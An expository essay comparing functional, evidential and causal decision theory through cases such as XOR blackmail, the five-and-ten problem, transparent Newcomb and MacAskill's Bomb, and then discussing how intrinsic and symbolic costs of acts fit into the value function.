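The lesion case is still awkward for them, because if every agent runs the same procedure on the same preferences, the lesion can't make some of them smoke and others abstain. They therefore let the lesion change how much people like smoking, and stipulate that the agent can't tell which preferences she has. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. Levinstein and Soares later defended FDT with other examples in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020).

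### A letter about termites

XOR blackmail separates FDT from EDT without asking the agent to be ignorant of her own preferences. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two".) A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these holds:

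- she has termites
- she will pay on receiving the letter

The letter explains all this. Suppose it arrives, and that she previously thought termites 1% likely.

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

An evidential agent conditions on the letter and on her act. Given the letter, paying means she has no termites, and refusing means she has them. Paying is worth −1,000 and refusing −1,000,000, so she pays.

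A causal agent also conditions on the letter, and then has some credence t that there are termites. Her act doesn't affect t. Paying is worth −1,000,000t − 1,000 and refusing is worth −1,000,000t, so she refuses.

An FDT agent refuses for another reason. She uses the letter to identify which variable to intervene on, namely the output of her procedure when the input is "letter", but she doesn't condition on the letter. That output affects whether a letter comes but not whether she has termites. She loses 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990 on average if the output is "pay", and $10,000 if it is "refuse".

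If the output is "pay" and she has termites, no letter comes and she pays nothing, so the value function should count the $1,000 only when she hands it over. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, notes that FDT sometimes evaluates an act only by scenarios in which the agent doesn't perform it. The a in V(o,a) therefore has to be what she does in the scenario rather than what her procedure would output on an input she never receives.

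The tickle defence doesn't help the evidential agent, however well she knows herself, because the link between her act and the termites comes from the letter, which she has already read. In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, the bad news is a scandal that has a 0.4% chance of happening and would cost $150 million, and the letter asks for $100 million. An agent who would pay loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one who would refuse.

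### Supposing something contradictory

Logic determines what a deterministic program outputs on a given input. If the twins' program outputs "cooperate", then the statement "it outputs 'defect'" contradicts arithmetic, just as "6288 + 1048 = 7337" does. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so if we suppose that the program outputs "defect", we can derive both that the twin defects and that the twin cooperates.

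Conditioning doesn't avoid the problem, because someone who knew all the logical facts would assign the false output probability zero and so couldn't condition on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares first write their formula with an operator called "true", which would update the agent's credences on a logical statement. They don't know how to define it, so they assume instead that someone has supplied the right graph. They say that perhaps the largest open problem for FDT is how to work out this graph from observation and experiment.

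To avoid this problem, they also consider having the agent ask what would happen if she used a *different* decision function. This supposition is possible, but the predictor has modelled the function she actually uses. For the forecast to change along with her choice, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as if it had another output, which is the same impossible supposition as before.

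Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty with logical counterfactuals technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison is fair for an agent who hasn't yet worked out what she will do, but less helpful for one who already knows. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an FDT agent facing the two boxes to be almost certain that she will take only one.

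Schwarz points out that mathematicians also suppose things they know to be false when they prove a claim by deriving a contradiction from its negation. In those proofs, they accept whatever follows from the supposition. If an FDT agent did the same, it could conclude that two-boxing would leave the opaque box empty, but also that it would leave a million in it, because anything follows from a contradiction.

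One of his two further worries is that the agent's credences become incoherent. She presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while supposing an output that those axioms rule out. She then gives probability 1 to the axioms and probability 0 to something they imply, which no probability function allows. This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's representation theorem covers FDT, because the theorem assumes that credences stay coherent when the agent supposes an act.

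The other worry is that an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different output in one problem may be unable to hold its outputs in all other problems fixed. She might then choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different kind of problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal agents also imagine impossible things, since they picture their act changing while the output of their decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this, because a causal agent who imagines taking one box can also imagine that her decision function outputs "one box" and that the predictor got it wrong. His answer works for a fallible predictor, but it is harder to maintain for exact twins. If both twins run the same function correctly, their outputs match, so the causal agent would have to imagine a fault in one of them.

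### Finding the algorithm in the world

Soares and Fallenstein examine two ways of making logical counterfactuals precise. They present both as versions of updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In that theory, the agent chooses a whole policy rather than a single action.

One proposal uses a graph with a node for the algorithm. Drawing this graph requires finding every place where the algorithm runs. A detailed physical model of the world contains molecules or transistors but doesn't label the programs they implement. A copy of the algorithm might be written in another programming language, or disguised so that nobody would recognise it.

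Finding all the exact copies still wouldn't be enough, because the graph also has to show how a different output would affect agents that aren't exact copies. The twin that matches 80% of the time needs an arrow from the program and another from a source of randomness. Other agents may base their decisions on a rough model of the program. Soares and Fallenstein have no general method for working out all these effects.

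The other proposal does without a graph. Let A() be the output of the agent's program, and let E() be the outcome that the whole environment produces, with the agent in it. The procedure goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o and each action a, it checks whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves the statement:

**if A() = a, then E() = o**

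The procedure returns the first action for which there is such a proof. In the twin case, it starts with the outcome worth 4 and finds no proof that either action leads to it. It then moves on to the outcome worth 3, finds a proof that cooperating leads to it, and cooperates. We don't have to specify where the twin is, because a proof that connects A() to E() has to account for the twin.

### The five-and-ten problem

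The "if" in these statements is the material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false. So if the program doesn't take action a, "If A() = a, then E() = o" is true for every outcome o.

The five-and-ten problem shows how this can mislead a program that reasons about itself. The program can take either $5 or $10, and it wants as much money as possible. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider this statement, S:

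*If the program takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0.*

1. Suppose the program finds a proof of S. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the $5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, simply because its "if" part is false.
4. So if the program finds a proof of S, S is true. The program's own proof system can establish this by following steps 1 to 3.
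5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S", it can prove S itself.

There is therefore a proof of S. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the $5. What the program proved is true, but the claim about the $10 is *spurious*. That claim is true only because the program doesn't take the $10, so it is no guide to what the program would get by taking it.

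The procedure in Soares and Fallenstein avoids this problem because it starts with the best outcome, 10, and looks for an action that leads to it. There is a direct proof that taking the $10 does. A spurious proof that taking the $5 leads to 10 would require a proof that the program doesn't take the $5. If that proof existed and the procedure checked the $5 first, it would take the $5, and a false statement would have been proved in arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with the general argument that the procedure reliably picks the best provable option when it is choosing for itself.

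The procedure can still go wrong about other programs. Suppose three actions, High, Med and Low, lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and we ask which action is best for a program that always outputs Low. Arithmetic easily proves that this program doesn't output Med. It therefore proves "if the program outputs Med, the outcome is 3", and the procedure may return Med as the best choice. When reasoning about itself, the procedure avoids bad choices because it can't prove in advance which actions it won't take, not because it can determine what would happen if it took them.

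Soares and Fallenstein list other problems:

- **Computability.** No actual computer can check in every case whether a proof exists. They accept this, because they want a definition of the best choice rather than a practical method.
- **Chance.** The procedure needs a proof that an action leads to a particular outcome, and in a world with real randomness there may not be one. Switching to probabilities conditional on "A() = a" would bring back the problem of outputs with probability zero.
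- **Being predictable.** In a game devised by Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each gets their own number in dollars if the two add up to 10 or less. A human who knows that the program can predict her writes 9. The program foresees this and writes 1, so the better predictor gets the worse deal.

The later *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, edited by Yudkowsky and last updated in 2022, still describes both methods as incomplete. Proof search has odd edge cases, and it isn't clear that the graphs can represent anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places. The *Introduction* also argues that FDT is no less formal than versions of CDT that take the probabilities of counterfactuals as given. The comparison holds for Gibbard and Harper's theory, but a causal agent with a graph can test at least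 some of the graph's arrows by experiment.

### Three theories on one graph

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put the three theories side by side without solving this problem. A *mechanised* graph gives each ordinary variable an extra parent, its mechanism, which sets how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of a choice is the agent's decision rule. For Newcomb's problem, the main paths are:

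- rule → choice → payoff
- rule → predictor's method → forecast → payoff

Each theory performs a different operation on this graph:

| | Operation | What the agent needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on the choice and on her observations | How choices and payoffs go together among similar agents |
| CDT | Intervene on the choice, and condition on her observations | What happens when someone sets the choice from outside |
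| FDT | Intervene on the rule, without conditioning on her observations | What would differ if the rule were different wherever it runs |

The evidential agent learns about her rule, and so about the forecast, from her choice, while the causal agent learns nothing about either from her intervention. Intervening on the rule changes the payoff through both the action and the forecast.

An evidential agent could get her probabilities by watching similar agents. A causal agent could get hers from a randomised experiment, if the predictor couldn't foresee which choice each subject would be assigned. MacDermott and colleagues can't say how an FDT agent would find out what she needs to know, even in principle. They think answering that would require a formal theory of logical causality, which has yet to be developed.

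In the twins case, the graph depends on what it means to change a rule. If it means altering the compiled program in one machine, the shared source code is a common cause of the two rules, and changing one rule does not change the other. If it means changing how the source code compiles everywhere, an arrow runs from one twin's rule to the other's. FDT uses this second, logical graph.

FDT therefore departs from CDT in two ways, which another version of Newcomb's problem helps to distinguish. In *transparent Newcomb*, both boxes are see-through, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it forecasts that the agent will leave the $1,000 in the first box when she sees the million. An agent who sees that the second box is full and conditions on that fact will take both boxes under either EDT or CDT. With a 99% accurate predictor, agents who would do this average about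 $11,000. An agent who has settled on taking only the second box when it is full averages $990,010, if she also takes the $1,000 whenever the second box is empty.

The FDT agent takes one box here because she doesn't condition on what she sees, a property that MacDermott and colleagues call *updatelessness*. A causal agent who chose her rule without conditioning on her observations would also take one box, even without logical causation. But she would still defect against her twin, because her rule doesn't affect the twin's in the physical graph.

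An updateless *evidential* agent takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem and cooperates with her twin. She also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, because before any letter arrives, being someone who would pay is no evidence about termites. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to recommend different actions only in questionable problems such as the smoking lesion. If they are right, agents can get most of FDT's results without logical counterfactuals, though their credences about their own rules must still be strictly between 0 and 1.

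### The Bomb case

William MacAskill argues against updatelessness with an example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted you would take Right, so she put the bomb in Left, where you can see it. You are the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

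Under both EDT and CDT, you take Right. Under FDT, you intervene on what your algorithm outputs in this situation. If it outputs "Left", the simulation almost certainly did too, in which case there is no bomb. Let L be the dollar value you place on avoiding this death. Outputting "Left" has an expected cost of L/10²⁴, while outputting "Right" costs $100. If L is below $10²⁶, you therefore take Left under FDT, and you burn to death.

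MacAskill thinks any decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which FDT violates. Under this principle, if you are certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act will give you, you should take the act that gives you the most.

Defenders reply that the example focuses on the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor failed. Someone who would take Left in this position nearly always finds no bomb and saves $100. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* says such objections come from not taking subjunctive dependence seriously. Some defenders add that the person who sees the bomb might be the predictor's simulation, though this gives her a reason to take Left only if she cares what happens to the real person.

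The defenders are right that taking Left is the better policy to have before the predictor makes her forecast. But MacAskill's principle is about someone who already knows what she predicted, so the two sides disagree about when to evaluate the act. The objection to ignoring the note also applies to an updateless causal agent, who would presumably take Left as well. An agent who used logical counterfactuals but conditioned on the note would take Right, just as she would take both boxes in transparent Newcomb.

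The example also requires the predictor to forecast how you would respond to *this* note. Otherwise, you could make every forecast wrong by always taking the box you weren't forecast to take. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about transparent Newcomb, and recommend that forecasts depend on the agent's rule rather than her choice.

### Which correlations count?

MacAskill's other objections are about logical dependence. A predictor doesn't have to run your algorithm. It might know only where you come from, and that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. An FDT agent would apparently treat this as a mere statistical correlation and take both boxes. If so, FDT recommends one-boxing in only a small share of possible Newcomb problems. Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept this, but MacAskill thinks the intuition for one-boxing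 never depended on how the predictor worked.

There is also no sharp line between a lesion and a predictor. We can construct a series of physical processes that fill the box, each slightly more like a mind modelling the agent than the one before. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change would make FDT switch from taking two boxes to taking one.

MacAskill also argues that there isn't always a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign wherever ours shows a minus. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreign minus sign means "positive", but different functions if it means "negative". The circuits don't determine what the sign means, so whether your choice is logically connected to the forecast could depend on how someone chooses to read the predictor's symbols.

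This last objection seems less serious for an ordinary simulation. The predictor fills the box or leaves it empty according to what the simulation does, so her use of the output gives it a meaning. The objection is harder to answer for the looser resemblances that FDT would have to rely on to cover most real predictors.

### Do FDT agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly by claiming that it matches or beats its rivals in all *fair* problems, meaning those where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. Schwarz replies that causal theorists won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. He sees no neutral standard by which FDT always outperforms its rivals.

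Whether paying a blackmailer looks better than refusing can depend on which people you compare. Schwarz imagines that you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. He thinks it would be insane not to pay. FDT agents refuse if the blackmailer rarely targets people who wouldn't pay. Suppose she always blackmails people who would pay, ruin costs $1,000,000, and she wrongly targets a refuser with probability e. Refusing then costs $1,000,000e on average and paying costs $1, so an FDT agent refuses only if e is below one in a million. When e is that low, refusers do better on average across everyone she might have blackmailed, even though payers do far better among the people she has already blackmailed.

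In another of Schwarz's examples, even that wider comparison seems to go against FDT. You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable, though you would still value existing. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might well not exist, so as a follower of FDT you have children and are miserable. A causal agent in your position has no children and avoids that misery. One reader objected that the story is inconsistent, since each father would need a father who reasoned the same way. Schwarz answered that he meant a case where the connection is only probable.

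Schwarz agrees that it would often be useful to cooperate with a twin or resist blackmail, but he would get this from the agent's values instead. Suppose each twin cares about the other's payoff as much as her own, so that the value of an outcome is the sum of the two payoffs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | 4 |
| Defect | 4 | 2 |

Cooperating is now better by 2 in both columns, so a causal agent cooperates whatever she thinks her twin will do. Her probabilities are the same as before, and only the value function has changed. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz considers correct.

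## How can a cost of acting be built into the value function?

Schwarz's altruistic twins cooperate because of how they value the outcomes. An agent can also care about an act for its own sake, for example because she finds it tiring or pleasant, or thinks it wrong. The value function V(o,a) can include this because it depends on the act a as well as the outcome o. Whether such a cost affects the dispute over probabilities depends mainly on whether it is the same in every outcome.

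### Two uses of a value function with two inputs

Stern writes V(x,y) for the value of what happens when an agent takes action x in state y. V needs both inputs because the state alone usually doesn't determine what happens. In Newcomb's problem, if the opaque box is full, the agent gets $1,000,000 by taking it alone and $1,001,000 by taking both. The value therefore depends on her action even if she doesn't care how many boxes she takes.

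In V(o,a), the outcome o already describes what results, so the act a makes a further difference only if the agent cares about it apart from its results. We can test this by asking whether she would prefer one of two acts with the same results. Suppose a shop will refund a customer's $100 whatever reason she gives for returning a coat, and nobody will ever check. If the money is worth 100 to her and she dislikes lying enough to subtract 30, then V($100, truth) is 100 and V($100, lie) is 70. Effort can lower the value in the same way. In the earlier example of the rock and the window, a broken window was worth 10 if you did nothing and 9 if you threw the rock that broke it. An act can also add value, as smoking does by adding 10 with or without cancer.

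It isn't always obvious whether a payoff belongs to the act or to the outcome. Schmidtz and Wright use the same letter, K, for the $1,000 in the clear box and for the pleasure of smoking, and the two problems then have the same table. The agent gets K for certain by taking both boxes or by smoking. It seems natural to count the money as part of the outcome, because she would want it however she got it, and the pleasure as part of the act, but the arithmetic is the same either way.

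### When the cost leaves the sum

Suppose the cost of an act is the same whatever the outcome:

**V(o,a) = u(o) − c(a)**

Here u(o) is the value of the outcome and c(a) is the intrinsic cost of acting. For smoking, c is −10. Putting this into the formula for expected utility gives:

- EU(a) = Σ_o P_a(o) × [u(o) − c(a)]
- = Σ_o P_a(o) × u(o) − c(a) × Σ_o P_a(o)
- = Σ_o P_a(o) × u(o) − c(a)

The last step needs only the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. It doesn't matter whether the agent got them by conditioning, by intervening or by supposing that her algorithm has a certain output. An act a is therefore better than an act b if and only if:

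**Σ_o [P_a(o) − P_b(o)] × u(o) > c(a) − c(b)**

The theories disagree about the left-hand side. The right-hand side is the same for all of them.

The full cost can be moved outside the sum only if the agent performs the act in every scenario the theory counts. Two cases from earlier sections don't meet this condition. In Gallow's coin bet, both of the relevant counterfactuals have probability zero, so under Gibbard and Harper's formula the whole sum is zero, including any cost inside it. In XOR blackmail, an FDT agent whose procedure outputs "pay" hands over the $1,000 only in the 99% of cases without termites, so her average cost is $990.

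In *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023) use the additive form to study when predicting a person's outcome is helpful. The decision-maker might be a college official who wants students to return for a second year. The official chooses the action that maximizes the expected value of the outcome under a do-operation minus the cost of the action, where doing nothing costs 0.

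In their simplest model, a good outcome requires two hidden conditions. Suppose a student will return only if she isn't overworked at a job and has mastered the basic material. Each condition fails independently with probability 0.25, the official can fix only the overwork, by giving financial aid, and the student's return is worth 1. If the official has a perfect forecast that she will drop out but doesn't know why, the probability that aid will keep her is 0.1875/0.4375, or about 0.43, so aid is worth giving only if it costs less than that. If the official instead knows that she is overworked but has no forecast, aid works with probability 0.75 and is worth giving at any cost below 0.75.

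### How large the cost has to be

In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, the expected value of one-boxing is $799,000 higher than that of two-boxing under EDT. Suppose each act also has an intrinsic cost to the agent. An evidential agent then takes both boxes only if one-boxing costs her over $799,000 more than two-boxing, perhaps because she hates leaving money behind. Under CDT, two-boxing is better by $1,000, so a causal agent takes one box only if two-boxing costs her over $1,000 more than one-boxing, perhaps because it makes her feel greedy.

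In the lesion example, an evidential agent smokes only if the pleasure is worth more than 24, as before, while a causal agent smokes if it is worth more than 0.

| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes if the extra cost of one-boxing is above | 799,000 | −1,000 | 799,000 |
| Smokes if the pleasure is above | 24 | 0 | 0 |

EDT and CDT recommend different choices if the extra cost of one-boxing is between −1,000 and 799,000. This range is 800,000 wide because conditioning on taking one box rather than both raises the probability of the million by 0.8. An intrinsic cost can move an agent out of the range, but only a less accurate predictor would narrow it. If the predictor is right with probability x, the upper limit is 2,000,000x − 1,001,000. At x = 0.5, this equals the lower limit of −1,000, so the range disappears.

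The sign of the cost can also show which kind of reason favours an act. In the case of the pregnant woman and the oracle, Stern stipulates that she would find smoking "a bit unpleasant", so the only thing in its favour is that it would be good news about why her baby will be underweight.

### Costs that depend on what happens

For the student deciding whether to study, the lost fun costs 4 if she passes and 6 if she fails. Her value function is u(o) − c(o,a), with a cost that depends on the outcome as well as the act. The expected cost is then:

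**Σ_o P_a(o) × c(o,a)**

The expected cost of studying depends on P_a(o), so EDT and CDT can disagree about it. In the version where diligent people are more likely to study, her probability of passing if she studies is 0.9 under EDT and 0.74 under CDT. The expected cost is therefore 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2 under EDT and 0.74 × 4 + 0.26 × 6 = 4.52 under CDT. Studying has both a lower expected reward and a higher expected cost under CDT.

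An agent can also be unsure what an act will cost because she doesn't know something about herself. Suppose exertion costs 15 if she is ill and 5 if she is well. She thinks it 30% likely that she is ill, but people who exert themselves are ill only 10% of the time, and exertion has no effect on the illness. The expected cost of exerting herself is:

- conditioning: 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 6
- intervening: 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 5 = 8

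If exertion is certain to bring a benefit worth 7, and illness matters only because it makes exertion harder, she exerts herself under EDT and rests under CDT.

Illness is usually bad in itself as well. Suppose it is worth −20, and she is equally likely to exert herself or rest, so that P(ill|rest) is 0.5. Under EDT, exertion is worth 7 − 6 − 2 = −1 and rest is worth −10. Exertion's advantage over rest has grown from 1 to 9, because exertion is now good news about her health as well as about how hard it will be. Under CDT, exertion is worth 7 − 8 − 6 = −7 and rest is worth −6, so rest is still better by 1.

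If the correlation existed entirely because exertion keeps people well, intervening would lower the probability of illness to 0.1, and both theories would give an expected cost of 6.

Describing the outcome too briefly can hide this disagreement. If the outcome is just "finishes the race", which is worth 7, the agent has to subtract an expected cost to fill in V(finishes, exerts). That expected cost is 6 or 8 depending on her theory, so the theories no longer share a value function. If the outcomes are instead "finishes while ill" and "finishes while well", their values are −8 and 2 under both theories (leaving aside the −20 for illness itself), and the theories differ only in the probabilities. So o should include anything that affects the cost of the act and that the act might be evidence about.

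### Writing the act into the outcome

If the outcome includes the act, the value function can be V(o) instead of V(o,a). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, counts "the effort of studying and the benefit of passing" as a single outcome.

A value function V(o,a) can always be replaced by one that depends only on outcomes, if the description of each outcome includes the act. We replace each outcome o with the pair "o and a" and give the pair the value V(o,a). When the agent evaluates a, this pair has probability P_a(o), and any pair that contains a different act has probability zero. Each act's expected value is the same as before under any of the theories, so the choice between V(o,a) and a longer description of the outcome can't change what an agent should do.

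Jeffrey's framework already includes the action in what it values, since its V(o,a) is the desirability of "a and o". Savage's framework allows this too, since an outcome can be anything that happens to the agent. But Savage assumes that the agent has preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. If "gets $100 by lying" and "gets $100 honestly" are both outcomes, one of these assignments gives her the first if tomorrow's coin lands heads and the second if it lands tails. No act available today could do that, because she will have either lied or not by the time the coin lands. She can still calculate with outcomes that include the act, but she would need preferences about impossible acts to satisfy Savage's assumptions.

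A broader worry is that if outcomes can include anything, expected utility theory no longer rules out any pattern of choices. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. No assignment of utilities to the three drinks can explain this. But if each outcome also includes the drink she turned down, there are six outcomes, and we can give a utility of 1 to the three she chose and 0 to the others. The same method would work for any other pattern.

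In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez holds that decision theory must specify how finely to distinguish outcomes, whatever its purpose, according to a review by Buchak (2009). One sensible restriction is to treat two outcomes as different only if the agent has some reason to care about the difference, apart from the choice we are trying to explain. The effort of studying is such a difference. Whether coffee was available when the agent chose tea usually isn't, though it might be if turning down the coffee would offend the host.

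The additive form is more restrictive still, because it gives each act a single cost that must stay the same when the probabilities and the other stakes change. If smoking is worth 10 in the lesion problem, it should also be worth 10 to someone who knows she doesn't have the lesion. This restriction stops us from inventing a new cost for each choice, though it doesn't guarantee that we can infer an agent's costs from her choices.

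### Symbolic utility

Some acts matter to people because of what they stand for. In *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, Nozick calls this *symbolic utility*. He starts with the Freudian explanation of compulsive hand-washing, in which washing symbolises being free of guilt. The symbolism alone doesn't explain why someone keeps washing, so Nozick argues that the value of being free of guilt must also transfer to the washing. In ordinary decision theory, an act gets value from the results it may produce. Nozick adds that an act can also get value from a situation it symbolises, even if it doesn't bring that situation about.

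One sign of symbolic utility is that people persist with an act despite strong evidence that it doesn't have the effect they supposedly want. Nozick suggests that some measures against drugs might be an example, because they symbolise reducing drug use. Someone who wants to end such a policy may therefore need to propose another that symbolises the same goal without doing the same harm.

He also applies the idea to personal principles such as "never eat snacks between meals". Once someone has adopted this principle, eating one snack might make her eat more snacks later, for instance by discouraging her. It might also reveal that her willpower was already weak. Suppose today's snack would give her pleasure worth 12, and she now values each later snack at −2. She expects to eat 10 more snacks later if she eats today's than if she doesn't, but eating today's would cause only 4 of them. Under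 EDT the snack is worth 12 − 20 = −8, so she resists. Under CDT it is worth 12 − 8 = 4, so she eats it.

Nozick thinks she may also treat this snack as standing for all the snacks that the principle forbids. This can put her off eating it even if doing so would neither cause nor predict further snacking. That is a cost of the act itself, so it would go into V rather than P.

Nozick thinks it can be rational to count such costs, because a life without symbolic values would be poorer. For example, treating people with respect can symbolise being on the side of what is valuable, and this can be part of someone's reason for acting ethically. He allows that symbolic values can also do great harm, and mentions the people who died in duels to defend their honour. He recommends keeping track of which connections are symbolic and which are causal, and looking for a less harmful symbol when the actual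 consequences are very bad.

If an act always had the same symbolic value, it would fit easily into c(a). Nozick denies that it does, because a one-half chance of reaching a goal doesn't always have half the symbolic utility of reaching it. It may not symbolise the goal at all. Certainty can have a symbolic value of its own too. Suppose a prize is worth 100 and being certain of it is worth an extra 5:

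| | Value of the lower chance | Value of the higher chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.8 to 0.9 | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| From 0.9 to 1 | 90 | 105 | 15 |

Now suppose the agent first has to win a coin toss to get any of these chances. The probabilities 0.8, 0.9 and 1 become 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5, and the values become 40, 45 and 50. Each step is now worth 5, so the special value of certainty has disappeared. Nozick takes this as a sign that the value was symbolic.

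The value of certainty also affects how we measure utilities. The standard method offers someone a sure thing and finds the gamble that she considers equally good. If the sure thing is worth 50 to her and its certainty adds 5, she will match it to a 55% chance of a prize worth 100, and we will overestimate its value. Nozick suggests offering a one-half chance of each option instead, so that neither is certain. She then matches the sure thing to a 50% chance of the prize.

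An agent could still assign each act a number that includes its symbolic value, as long as she describes the act together with its odds. But she couldn't reuse that number if the odds changed. She would need a theory of how symbolic value changes with probability, and Nozick says nobody has developed one yet. He doesn't know, for instance, how much value an act keeps if it symbolises something only through a long chain of associations.

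### Decision value

Nozick proposed that an agent should combine these different kinds of value into a *decision value*. *Nozick's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a weighted sum of evidential and causal utility to which he adds symbolic utility. If E(a) and C(a) are the evidential and causal expected utilities and S(a) is the symbolic utility, then:

**DV(a) = w_E × E(a) + w_C × C(a) + w_S × S(a)**

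The weights reflect how much importance the agent gives to each kind of value. The idea came partly from Newcomb's problem. Few people have absolute confidence in either dominance reasoning or conditional expected utility. As Schmidtz and Wright explain, someone with absolute confidence in dominance reasoning would take both boxes even if the clear box held only a dollar, and someone with absolute confidence in conditional expected utility would take one box even if the clear box held nearly a million.

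Their second claim needs a better predictor than the 90% accurate one they use. If the clear box holds s dollars, one-boxing is better by 800,000 − s under EDT, so an evidential agent takes both boxes once s is above 800,000. Under CDT, one-boxing is worse by s. Suppose there is no symbolic utility and the other two weights are w for evidential value and 1 − w for causal value. The agent then takes one box if:

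**800,000w > s**

With equal weights, she switches to taking both boxes when the clear box holds more than $400,000. In the usual problem, where the clear box holds $1,000, she takes one box if w is above 0.00125. A small weight on evidential value is enough because the evidential comparison involves much more money than the causal one.

In the lesion example, smoking is worse than not smoking by 14 under EDT and better by 10 under CDT. The agent smokes if 10 − 24w is positive, which means w is below about 0.42. With w between 0.00125 and 0.42, she takes one box and also smokes, as an FDT agent would. But her choices depend only on the stakes, not on any distinction between a predictor and a lesion. With w at 0.1, she would stop smoking if cancer were ten times as bad.

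A serious weakness of the formula is that its recommendations depend heavily on w, but it gives neither causal nor evidential theorists a reason to accept a particular value of w. A causal theorist thinks that evidence about things the agent can't influence should count for nothing, and an evidential theorist sees no reason to add a causal calculation to the evidential one. The agent also needs to put symbolic utility on the same scale as E(a) and C(a), which already share a scale because both average the same V(o,a).

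Symbolic utility may not need a separate term, either. Suppose each act has a fixed symbolic value S(a), and the evidential and causal weights add up to 1. If the agent adds w_S × S(a) to V(o,a), the evidential and causal expected values both rise by that amount, and so does the decision value. A separate term would add the same amount, so including both would count the symbolic value twice. Nozick's strongest reason for a separate term is therefore his claim that symbolic utility doesn't follow an expected value formula.

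*Nozick, Ramsey, and symbolic utility* (2008) defends the separate role in another way. Ramsey measured utilities using bets on *ethically neutral* propositions, those whose truth the agent doesn't care about for its own sake. If someone cares how a coin lands, her bets on it depend on that as well as on how much she values the prizes. The paper compares symbolic utility to the value of propositions that aren't ethically neutral. It argues that symbolic utility is part of the apparatus that constructs expected utility, so we can't reduce it to expected utility. On this view, decision value should replace expected utility as the central idea of decision theory, with expected utility as a good enough approximation when nothing symbolic is at stake.

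The comparison shows that we have to be careful about which bets we use to measure utilities. It gives less support to replacing expected utility once we have a scale, because we can then often describe an outcome as "wins the prize and the coin lands heads" and give it whatever value the agent attaches to the combination.

### Causal limits on the value of an act

If an act can have a different value in different circumstances, which circumstances should be allowed to matter? Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes an answer based on causal graphs. He defines the value of x given y as the amount that x adds when y is already in place:

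**u(x|y) = u(x,y) − u(y)**

For an act and an outcome, u(a|o) is the value that the act contributes beyond the outcome. It therefore plays the part of −c(o,a).

Vassend's condition concerns a variable's *children*, which are its direct effects, and its *ancestors*, which are its direct and indirect causes. Once we hold the children fixed, the value that the variable adds shouldn't depend on anything else in the graph, except possibly its ancestors. If N is any set of the other variables, then:

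**u(X | children of X, N) = u(X | children of X)**

In his example, a doctor can give a patient an antibiotic, which may relieve the symptoms or cause an adverse reaction. A risk factor makes the reaction more likely. If we know whether the patient's symptoms improve and whether she has a reaction, the risk factor makes no further difference to the value of giving her the drug. It can still affect the drug's expected utility, because it changes the probability of a reaction. If doctors discovered that the "risk factor" had nothing to do with the reaction, it would be irrelevant to the value of giving the drug even before we knew how the patient responded.

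This is analogous to the ordinary Causal Markov Condition, in which, given a variable's parents, nothing except its effects is relevant to its probability. Here a variable's value depends on its effects, whereas its probability depends on its causes.

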